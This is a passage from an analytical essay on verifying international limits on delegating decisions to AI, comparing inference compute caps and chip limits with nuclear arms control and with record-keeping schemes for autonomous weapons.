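An average score can hide weaknesses in cheap models. Ember answered only 21% of the questions correctly on a test of knowledge, mostly because it declined to answer many of them. This matters less to an office that supplies the facts in a file, but a cheap model may miss facts in a long file. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, which cost five times as much per token. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks, but on a test of recall from long texts it scored 41% against the flagship's 82%. A ministry that handles two-page claims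 could therefore switch to the cheaper model long before one that handles two-hundred-page claims.

### When the model runs on a laptop

The formula assumes that the cap covers all of an institution's inference. But once a capable model fits on a workstation or laptop, the institution can run it outside the metered data center.

The models that could do this are open-weight, and they are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its general capability index. The gap is larger on some tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their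 models to public tests.

Most of the leading open-weight models are too large for a laptop, though *Memory Scarcity* reports that GLM-5.2 fits on a high-end workstation when heavily compressed. Smaller open models take somewhat longer to catch up with the frontier. *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best ones that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind. In August 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" after comparing it with models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

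Qwen has only 27 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. If such a laptop took a minute per decision and ran around the clock, it could make 1,440 decisions a day, and two could settle a million claims a year. They would use too little electricity for a power company to notice, and a chip registry that covered only specialized AI chips would not list them.

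Rising hardware prices could slow this down. Contract prices for ordinary computer memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity*, and the head of one manufacturer has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. But a government could still afford two laptops at the higher prices.

The lag matters only for decisions that need the newest models. If a model that anyone can already download is good enough to settle benefit claims, metering data centers gives the Verifier no head start.

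### The best decisions get dearer

The best available decision can get more expensive even as a decision of fixed quality gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Part of the improvement comes from using more tokens, because newer models reason at greater length and agents take more steps. Wonder leads Muse Spark 1.3 by seven points but costs nearly three times as much per task.

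The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will persist because reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for every time. Epoch AI replies that the burden is temporary for any particular ability. If costs keep falling at the fastest rate it considers plausible, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it will cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

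Ord and Epoch AI could both be right. A spending cap would then allow fewer decisions by the best available model each year, but more decisions of today's quality. Suppose the cap covers a thousand decisions by today's best model. If a decision by the best available model triples in cost each year, the cap will cover only 37 of them in three years. If the cost of a decision of today's quality falls by a factor of five each year (*r* = 5), the cap could instead cover 125,000 of those.

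For most offices, the relevant cost is that of a fixed level of quality, because a benefit claim doesn't become harder to decide when a better model comes out. Cheap models also largely determine how many agents can run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models.

When decisions are made against an opponent, however, the standard for a good enough model rises every year. A military command, for example, needs a model that can keep up with the enemy's. A compute cap might force the command to choose between making a few decisions with the best model and many with a worse one. But it also has fewer decisions to make. In the earlier example, teams of agents could deliberate over a thousand decisions in a day with 29 chips. If the computation needed tripled every year, after three years the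 same thousand decisions would take about 780 chips, still under 1% of a data center with 100,000. A cap low enough to prevent this use would also rule out most other uses of AI.

### The same weakness in training thresholds

The training thresholds in laws such as the EU's AI Act face a similar criticism. Ansari points out that none of them attaches any obligation to inference, and summarizes two papers on why this matters. Hooker calls the thresholds shortsighted because they ignore gains from inference and assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability. Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to build a frontier model and stay below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or use far more inference than usual. As an example of the last, Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training when a model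 answers in one pass might require only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or tries many answers.

Better algorithms also make training more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year, so a Verifier has to monitor ever smaller amounts of compute. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in three years, well below the EU's threshold.

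Yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise that threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. The compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the most advanced models, but tracking a fixed ability would require lowering it. A cap meant to limit delegation should track a fixed ability, because the ability to settle a claim stays just as relevant when other models overtake it.

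### Falling caps, capability triggers and chip limits

Negotiators could make the cap fall on a schedule. If they divided it by *r* each year, the number of decisions it allowed would stay the same. But they would have to agree on *r* in advance, and any error would compound. If they divided a spending cap by 5 each year when *r* was actually 13, the cap would allow nearly 18 times the intended number of decisions after three years. If they lowered the cap too fast, they would leave too little room for translation and research, whose users want better models and may need more compute for them. Regular reviews could correct the rate, although a state that benefited from a loose cap could block the correction.

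A falling cap is also harder to check. If it starts at the full capacity of a data center and falls by a factor of 3.2 each year, after three years it will be 3% of capacity, as small as the accounting error in the earlier example. A Verifier could then no longer tell an institution obeying the cap from one using twice as much compute as it allows. The cap also would not limit AI run on laptops.

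Capability triggers avoid the problem of choosing a number of operations. They would apply to any model that reached a certain score on agreed tests, whether it was a small distilled model or a large one. According to Ansari, even researchers who find compute thresholds practical want capability evaluations alongside them. However, inspectors can test only the models they know about, and a model's score may understate what it can do in use. Ansari notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent when software gives it tools and a lasting memory.

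Governments can also delegate decisions to very simple software. Spain's VioGén only adds up weighted answers, so a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover much of the software that governments already use, whether that software advises officials or replaces them.

A cap on chips would be the easiest of the three to verify, because a registry can follow chips from the factory. If the treaty counted each chip by its speed, in units of one H100, faster chips would not loosen the cap, but better algorithms still would. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.2 each year, the work of the office's twenty chips would need less than one chip after three years. The largest known data center has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, so a state could give up 99.9% of such a site and still have enough for 75 offices today. The cap would not cover the laptops unless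 the parties also agreed to register consumer hardware.

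## Arms control and the difference between counting weapons and checking how they are operated

A cap on chips limits what an institution owns, while a limit on delegation restricts what it does with them. Nuclear arms control makes the same distinction. A state's *inventory* is its missiles, warheads and launchers. Its *operational posture* is how it sets up and uses them, including where the missiles point, how soon they could fly, and who can order a launch. The United States and Russia have made promises about both, sometimes in the same year, but they could check the promises about inventory far better than those about posture.

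### How the superpowers counted

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors checked the lists and watched the weapons being destroyed. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet.

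Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) recounts that US negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. They later asked for access to a single Soviet missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew that some violations could go undetected. US Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" (quoted in Harack et al.).

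The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Satellites can show a missile silo but not how many warheads are under the nose cone, so negotiators assigned each type of missile a number of warheads. Every Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads and every American Minuteman III as three. Inspectors could open a missile and check that it carried no more than its assigned number. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold.

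New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and the two countries exchanged data twice a year. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, pick one deployed missile and count its warheads. If a fifth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, ten random picks would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one. The two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

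The system still depended on politics. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that both countries had already abandoned the INF Treaty when Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023. New START expired in February 2026. But while the system operated, inspectors were counting things that changed slowly. A missile that carried four warheads on Monday would very probably carry four on Tuesday, because adding more takes a crew, equipment and time.

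### Missiles aimed at the ocean

In January 1994, US President Bill Clinton and Russian President Boris Yeltsin promised that by May 30 their strategic missiles would no longer have targets. Their statement, the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, commits the two countries to stop operating their nuclear forces day to day in a way that "presumes they are adversaries".

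According to the Federation of American Scientists, US crews removed the targeting data from three of the country's four types of strategic missile. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that always needed a target setting, so crews aimed it at the open ocean. They could restore the old targets within seconds or minutes.

Neither country could tell whether the other had done any of this. *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon* (1997) quotes a letter from US Defense Secretary William Perry admitting that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting". Weldon, a Republican congressman, said in a House debate that June that the Russian general Igor Sergeyev had told CBS the same about both countries' missiles (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998*, 1997). Weldon was using the issue to argue that Americans underrated the Russian threat, and he wanted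 Clinton to certify whether the United States could verify the pledge. Ron Dellums, the Democrat who spoke against Weldon's amendment, agreed that detargeting could not be verified, but replied that Congress should not demand certainty about things that nobody could verify.

By Weldon's count, Clinton had already assured Americans 130 times that Russian missiles no longer threatened them. The pledge did not even remove the danger of an accident. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel write in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997) that a Russian missile launched by mistake without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its primary wartime target.

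On the day they made this pledge, Clinton and Yeltsin also signed a statement with Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk. The US Department of State Dispatch's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994) records that crews were already deactivating missiles in Ukraine by removing their warheads. Yeltsin seems to have confused the two measures in 1997, when he announced in Paris that Russia would take the warheads off missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he meant only that Russia would stop targeting those countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge*. Removing the warheads would have taken weeks of visible work, while changing the targets would have taken only some typing.

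A ministry's promise to stop letting a model settle claims would be a promise about how a system is operated. The ministry could turn off automatic approval before an inspection and turn it back on afterward.

### Taking missiles off alert

Blair and colleagues wanted states to make missiles physically slower to launch. In 1997, they estimated that the United States and Russia could fire more than 5,000 nuclear weapons at each other within half an hour. In January 1995, Russian radar crews had tracked an unidentified rocket for about eight minutes before officers concluded that it was no threat, which left a few minutes until the deadline for responding to an attack. The rocket was a scientific probe sent to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people.

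The proposals differ in how long they take to reverse and how much the other side can see.

| Measure | Time to reverse | What the other side could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Lock open the ignition switches in missile silos | Days for a whole force | Little, because the switches are inside the silos |
| Disable the mechanism that opens the silo lid | As long as it takes to bring a crane to each silo | Heavy equipment at the silos |
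| Remove the warheads | Weeks | The work, by satellite, and the missing warheads, by START inspection |
| Keep submarines at sea on a lower level of alert | About 18 hours for US submarines | Nothing, without elaborate new arrangements |

The estimate for the switches comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015). In 1994, US commanders said that changing the status of all 580 land-based missiles would take about four days. The work may be quicker, since crews needed no more than two days when President George H. W. Bush took 450 missiles off alert in 1991.

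Bush gave that order without a treaty, and also stood down bombers that for decades had been ready to take off within minutes. A week later, Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. Two states can therefore change their posture quickly when both want to, even before they agree on how to check the change.

If missiles take longer to launch, each side might rush to restore its forces in a crisis, and the one that finished first might attack. The US government gave this reason for keeping its alert posture in 2010, according to NTI's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, calls the case for high alert circular, since each side keeps its forces on alert mainly because the other does. Blair accepted part of the objection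 in a later essay. Storing warheads away from their missiles makes a state's alert status easier to verify, but it also makes verification more important, because cheating would bring a larger advantage.

A military command could go back to letting software choose its targets without moving any equipment that its rival could see, so the rival would get no warning.

### First use and human control

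Some promises about posture cannot be checked until somebody breaks them. China has pledged since its first nuclear test, in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union made a similar pledge in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. A breach would be obvious, but only after the weapon had exploded. Before that, other states can only look for preparations that would make little sense under the pledge. For decades, China was thought to keep most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which made the pledge more believable. But this storage arrangement was evidence only of how quickly China could strike, and left open whether it would strike first.

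In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Neither government offered the other a way to check that it was keeping this promise. A state could break it by changing software inside its most secret command system.

The wording also permits a president to approve whatever the warning system recommends. Blair and colleagues describe Russian procedures that allowed a few minutes to detect an attack, a few for leaders to decide and a few to send the order. If an AI system had reported the 1995 rocket as an attack, Yeltsin could have refused to launch. He would therefore have met the first condition for deciding, that a different human judgment would change the outcome. It is much less certain that he would have noticed a reason to doubt the report, and he would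 have had almost no time to look for one.

Taking missiles off alert would also help with delegation in this case. If the warheads were in storage, a leader would have days or weeks to find out that the rocket was harmless. Inspectors could confirm that the leader had that time, though they still could not tell whether the leader used it to think.

### Turning a posture into something visible

Arms control has mainly dealt with this problem by replacing promises about behavior with physical conditions that are slow to change and easy to see, such as the removal of warheads. SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet treaty, applied the same idea to aircraft. It limited heavy bombers, but both countries also flew tankers and patrol aircraft built on the same airframes. These aircraft were left out of the bomber count only if they had *functionally related observable differences*, meaning visible features that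 showed they could not do a bomber's job.

The phrase "functionally related" in SALT II matters because paint can show a satellite which aircraft the owner calls a tanker, but a painted bomber can still drop bombs, while an aircraft without a bomb bay cannot. The US Senate never approved the treaty, although the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

An office has a few features like this, such as the lack of any link between a model and the payment system. But a clerk can still copy the model's answers into it by hand. A nameplate that reads "human reviewer" is closer to the coat of paint, because it doesn't change what the clerk can do.

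### When the rule depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents in types or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons program, so an inspector who correctly identifies the material may still not know whether anyone has broken the rule. The difference between advice and a decision raises a similar problem. After joining, the Soviet Union exploited the treaty's ambiguity by running a very large secret weapons program for years, much of it through a supposedly civilian organization.

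States spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to suspicious sites. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose biodefense work and company secrets. The negotiations then collapsed.

Technology was only part of the reason. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that governments also fought over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and its building may contain valuable secrets unrelated to any of them. Harack and colleagues add that the great powers had accepted the convention without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They thought biological weapons were less useful than chemical or nuclear ones.

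States might accept a promise about delegation that they cannot check for the same reason, if they thought a cheater would gain little. This is plausible for nuclear launch, where neither government obviously wants to hand the decision to AI. It is less plausible for choosing targets in a conventional war, where faster decisions could win battles.

### Too little transparency or too much

Coe and Vaynman use the transparency-security tradeoff described earlier to explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms. In their model, one state may secretly arm, and the other rewards it for holding back. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the arming state complies if

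[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the probability that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the probability that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is how much better off the state is if it succeeds than if it is caught, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the largest reward the other side could offer and then withdraw.

If *S* = 5, *G* = 30, *k* = 0.5 and λ = 10%, the right side of the inequality is 2.5, and monitoring must detect at least 44% of attempts. If an attempt takes no effort or resources (*k* = 0) and succeeds 15% of the time (λ = 15%), monitoring must detect at least 88%. Suppose monitoring that detects more than 60% of attempts would also reveal where to strike. Both states could then accept monitoring that detects between 44% and 60% of attempts in the first case, but no level would satisfy both in the second.

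Delegation looks more like the second case, because it needs no factory and can start at once. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone learns when a state has successfully armed, since new weapons bring bargaining power only if others know about them. This assumption fits delegation badly, because a command could delegate its decisions secretly and still benefit from making them faster. If success stayed secret, the required detection rate in the example would rise to 90%.

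The historical cases fit the theory well. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see, but not armies or air forces. British officials feared that inspections would reveal how few supplies Britain had, a problem one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The theory also explains why producing nuclear material is easier to monitor than turning it into a bomb. Production needs a few large plants, but the material could be made into a bomb at any of many military bases.

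It is harder to show that the tradeoff itself decided each outcome. Soviet leaders judged inspections less dangerous in the second round of INF talks than in the first, and then accepted them. Coe and Vaynman treat this new judgment as a cause of the agreement, but the leaders may have revised their judgment because they had come to want an agreement.

### The dead zone

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies weapons technologies by two properties to determine which make this tradeoff worst. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and therefore how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

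| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: technology creates few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: states rely on spying or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear materials: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

The same technology can move between these groups. In 1964, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets on large, well-known pads, so they could limit missiles without on-site inspections. Satellites moved in the opposite direction, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed once a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage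 one.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found five that were in the dead zone for at least part of their history. States reached only one agreement on a technology while it was in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Five is a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, but the contrast between missiles and satellites is persuasive because the same two governments negotiated over both.

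Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. That may be too pessimistic for training runs, since a large cluster is a visible industrial site. Daley places such clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. The forecast fits delegation better, if distinguishability means how easily an outsider can tell advice from decisions rather than military from civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, how states develop it, how they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. The same model on the same chips can advise or decide, and an office can switch between the two in a moment. Of the four criteria, only deployment gives an inspector much to look at, such as a direct link to a payment system. Integration is also high, because an inspector who studied how a ministry makes decisions would learn about most of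 its business.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behavior instead of capabilities and watch for its effects. This would work for a ban on destroying satellites, because the debris is visible. A limit on delegation already regulates behavior, but breaking it may have no distinctive effect. For example, a family whose benefits stop gets the same letter whether an official or a model made the decision.

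### Monitoring that reveals only the answer

Harack and colleagues think that new methods could change this calculation. They argue that there might be no tradeoff between transparency and security if a mechanism could show that a state was complying without revealing anything else. Arms control has already used simple versions of this idea. The INF sensor identified a banned missile without exposing the design of a permitted one, and New START let the host cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing what they looked like. Secure chips and cryptographic proofs could do something similar for computation.

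Daley doubts that the information would stay contained. Repeated reports that a laboratory had complied might reveal how often it ran experiments, especially to a rival that combined them with satellite images, power data and hiring records. Better AI could extract more from the same reports years later. States would then demand tighter limits on what they disclosed, which would increase doubt about compliance and lead rivals to ask for more access.

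Even if Harack and colleagues are right, protecting privacy solves only half of the problem for delegation. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it lets a state safely accept more monitoring, but it doesn't help inspectors tell a careful official from a clerk who signs everything. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors with unlimited access would always catch a cheater. That holds for hidden missiles, but an inspector could watch the clerk sign every document and still not know whether the clerk would have noticed a mistake. Harack and colleagues set aside agreements that are only about beliefs or intentions, because a Verifier would have nothing to observe.

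### A few missiles and millions of decisions

The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because government decisions are far more numerous and less uniform. New START covered 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side, at known bases. The office in the earlier example handles 10,000 files a day, or 3.65 million a year, and a government has many offices. The few people who can launch a missile are trained by their commanders in a fixed procedure, whereas thousands of officials decide claims in their own ways, and the same official may be less careful when tired in the late afternoon.

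Having many decisions to check can also help a Verifier. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no record of recent launch decisions to sample, and a first breach of the Lima promise could be catastrophic. An office makes thousands of decisions a day that a Verifier could examine, and it has colleagues who might talk and claimants who might complain. Delegating a few claims to AI would also do far less harm than delegating one launch, so a treaty on office work could tolerate some cheating.

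The physical remedy, however, works much better for missiles than for a benefits office. A missile without its warhead is just as useful on an ordinary day, because nobody intends to fire it. A benefits office has to act on its decisions every day, and if it needed weeks of visible work before it could pay a claim, the delay would hurt the people waiting for the money.

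## Autonomous weapons that look the same under human and computer control

A drone that attacks only on a person's command can look exactly like one that picks its own targets, whereas an inspector can see the difference between a missile with its warhead and one without. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) reports that around 40 countries had armed drones by 2024. Typically, an operator watches video from the drone and decides what to attack. With different software, the drone's own computer could make that decision. This is the case in which researchers have most closely studied how to verify whether a person or a computer decides.

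An inspector could ask to read the software, but armed forces would find that too intrusive. Even if the inspector found no autonomous mode, the owner could load a new version afterward. Altmann, a physicist, therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone can't attack by itself. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and weapon mounts under the wings. But many countries already own armed drones and won't give them up soon.

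It can be just as hard to tell after an attack whether a person or a computer controlled the weapon. In March 2021, a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. Turkey's president of defense industries denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology to do so (Kallenborn, 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*).

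### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking attacks after the fact. Under their treaty, an accountable person would have to select every target and order every attack. States would register their remotely operated weapons with an international treaty body, which would check the attacks as follows:

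1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Each of them might carry a physical key containing their code, and the weapon would not work without these keys.
2. A *glass box* on the console, so called because its design is open to everyone, computes a hash of the record and notes when the operator gave the command.
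3. A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot, notes the time and computes a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time stamp to the weapon, where the glass box stores them.
5. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes and check that the boxes work. The full records stay with the state.
6. Months later, the treaty body selects some attacks, either at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks for the full records. It hashes them again and compares the results with the hashes it already has.

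Suppose a drone fires at 14:03:10. A command recorded in the console's glass box at 14:03:08 could have caused the shot, but if the earliest command came at 14:03:12, no recorded command could have. If a state later edited the record to hide this, the hash would no longer match and the edit would be detected.

The delay keeps an enemy from learning anything useful while the fighting continues. Altmann expects the delay to last months, though probably not much longer than a year. A thief who stole the treaty body's hashes would learn nothing about the attacks. Altmann also expects the cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons, since armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks.

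Some weapons need different rules. A drone that destroys itself in the attack has to send its data to the console beforehand. Systems that shoot down incoming missiles, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, might have to be exempt because people can't react quickly enough.

### What the records prove

Matching records show that the console and the weapon were in contact around the time of the attack, that a command came before the shot, and that nobody has changed the records since. The video and the keys are evidence that a person gave the command. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave it.

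A hash also can't show that the original record was true. A state might have software issue the command while an operator's hands rest on the controls, and the glass box would record that scene just as it would a real one. Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. And if a state never registered a weapon, the treaty body would have no hashes from it.

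Even an accurate record doesn't prove that the person judged the target. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to hold fire unless they have enough information to tell combatants from civilians and weigh the likely harm "without relying on machine assessment". Taken literally, this rules out relying on a screen where software has already marked a truck as hostile. They also criticize a US military directive for requiring operators to "select" targets without making clear what selecting involves. Selecting might mean just saying "Go" when the screen shows only one possible target.

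The records would help to apply such a standard because they include what the operator saw. Investigators could easily distinguish a careful operator who watches a truck for four minutes before firing from a hasty one who fires two seconds after software draws a red box around it. But if the hasty operator learned to wait four minutes, only the red box would distinguish the two, and a state could leave it off the screen. People readily approve what software recommends, so a command to fire is weak evidence that the operator would have noticed if the truck had been an ambulance. The record also might not show which other trucks the software had passed over before it directed the camera to this one.

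So the scheme provides good evidence on the first condition for deciding, that a different human judgment would have changed the outcome, but much less on the second, that the person would have noticed a reason to judge differently.

### Speed, swarms and wreckage

Kallenborn looks for signs of autonomy that don't depend on the owner's records, such as reaction speed. If a drone responds to events much faster than a person could, an observer with suitable sensors might notice. A state could hide this by slowing its drones down, but it would lose much of the benefit of autonomy. Altmann thinks reaction time is probably the strongest military reason for wanting autonomous weapons, since a few seconds can decide a fight between equal opponents.

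Another sign is the number of drones. Suppose 200 drones attack 200 separate targets within a minute, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each target. The attacker would need 100 operators working at once. If it had only 20, software probably made most of the choices. Altmann would treat such an attack as a reason to ask for the records. However, Kallenborn points out that drones following preprogrammed GPS routes can produce a similar effect, and arms control experts worry less about that kind of autonomy. It would be more revealing if the drones reacted to events.

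Investigators can also examine drones that have crashed or been shot down. Russia and Ukraine have both fielded more than a million drones and lost a great many, so wreckage is plentiful. Flight logs, images and circuit boards may contain clues. The lack of any means of receiving commands is strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. Kallenborn also considers the lack of a specialized AI chip strong evidence that a drone could not operate autonomously. That seems less certain for simple weapons, since Kallenborn mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Drones with both a receiver and an AI chip are the hardest to verify, because they could have attacked under human or computer control.

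Kallenborn doesn't expect forensics to solve the problem. Military drones may be encrypted or may destroy themselves, and investigators lack the reference data they have for commercial models. Forensic findings would be more useful alongside other evidence, such as intercepted orders or a state's military doctrine. Even then, Kallenborn expects such checks to discourage the worst uses of autonomous weapons rather than prevent all of them.

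The two approaches could work well together. The treaty body would use suspicious speed or numbers to decide which records to open, and wreckage could reveal weapons that a state had never registered.

### What governments have agreed

No treaty body exists to do any of this. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of weapon. In November 2026, they agreed to start developing rules but left open whether these would be legally binding. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (ICRC 2026). Humanitarian groups warned that military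 AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy (Foulkes 2026, *Killer robots*).

In September, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the group's description of such a system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can attack with or without human control would therefore seem to count as autonomous even while a person is controlling it. Even with the drone's classification settled, another state would still want to know whether a person or the computer had chosen its targets.

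EJIL: Talk! also points out that the system may be a loose network of sensors, computers and weapons whose roles change from one attack to the next. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme is simplest with one console and one weapon. In a network, negotiators would have to decide which devices needed a glass box.

The September text requires "control and human judgment", where earlier drafts had "human judgement and control". The United Nations' transcript of the talks, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the discussion of this wording. Israel said that the old wording could suggest ongoing human control over the system, whereas people might exercise judgment through its design, the mission plan or the decision to activate it. Singapore argued that constant control was impossible in air defense, where threats arrive within seconds. The ICRC agreed that the law of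 war doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said that people must control its effects in each attack. Bangladesh worried that allowing indirect control could make human involvement merely "remote or procedural".

Before the group adopted the text, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment did not require constant direct human control, and that nothing in the report required states to share source code. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would satisfy Turkey on source code, because it needs only records and hashes. But it is designed for a rule that requires a human command for every attack. If a commander can comply by approving a type of target, an area and a time limit before launch, a drone may then attack five trucks without further orders, and the lack of a command for each attack is no longer evidence of a violation.

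The chair's summary of the September text, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covers prohibitions, human control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability, but mentions no verification measures. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), left each state to check its own compliance. States were to review the legality of their own weapons, investigate possible violations through internal mechanisms, and share their review practices if they wished. They were also to prevent automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft gave no way to measure this bias.

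Some governments probably prefer that human control be hard to verify. Russia told the other delegations in September that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control. Austria was disappointed by the text and complained about deleted paragraphs and major changes that a few delegations had requested at the last minute.

### Loans, budgets and policy drafts

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme of sealed records relies on three features of a drone attack. Attacks are separate events that inspectors can count, the weapon is a physical object that registers each shot independently of the console, and a named operator gives the command. Civilian decisions have these features to very different degrees, so a ministry or a bank may not be able to keep similar records.

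| Decision | Separate, countable events | Independent sign that something happened | Named person who gives the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone attack | Yes | The weapon's glass box | The operator |
| Credit decision | Yes, for each application | The applicant's letter and the bank's payments | The loan officer |
| Budget allocation | Partly, since one approval covers many choices | Payments, often months later | The minister, though many officials contribute |
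| Policy drafting | Only the final adoption | The published policy | The minister, though often not the author |

Credit decisions are the closest match to the weapons case. A bank could seal a record of what the loan officer saw and did for each application. With one 32-byte hash per record, an office handling 10,000 files a day would produce only 320 kilobytes of hashes daily. The applicant can provide evidence similar to that from a weapon. If every decision letter carried the hash of its record, an applicant could give the letter to an inspector, who would ask the bank for a matching record from before the letter went out. An office that sent refusals automatically would have to fake a human decision for each one.

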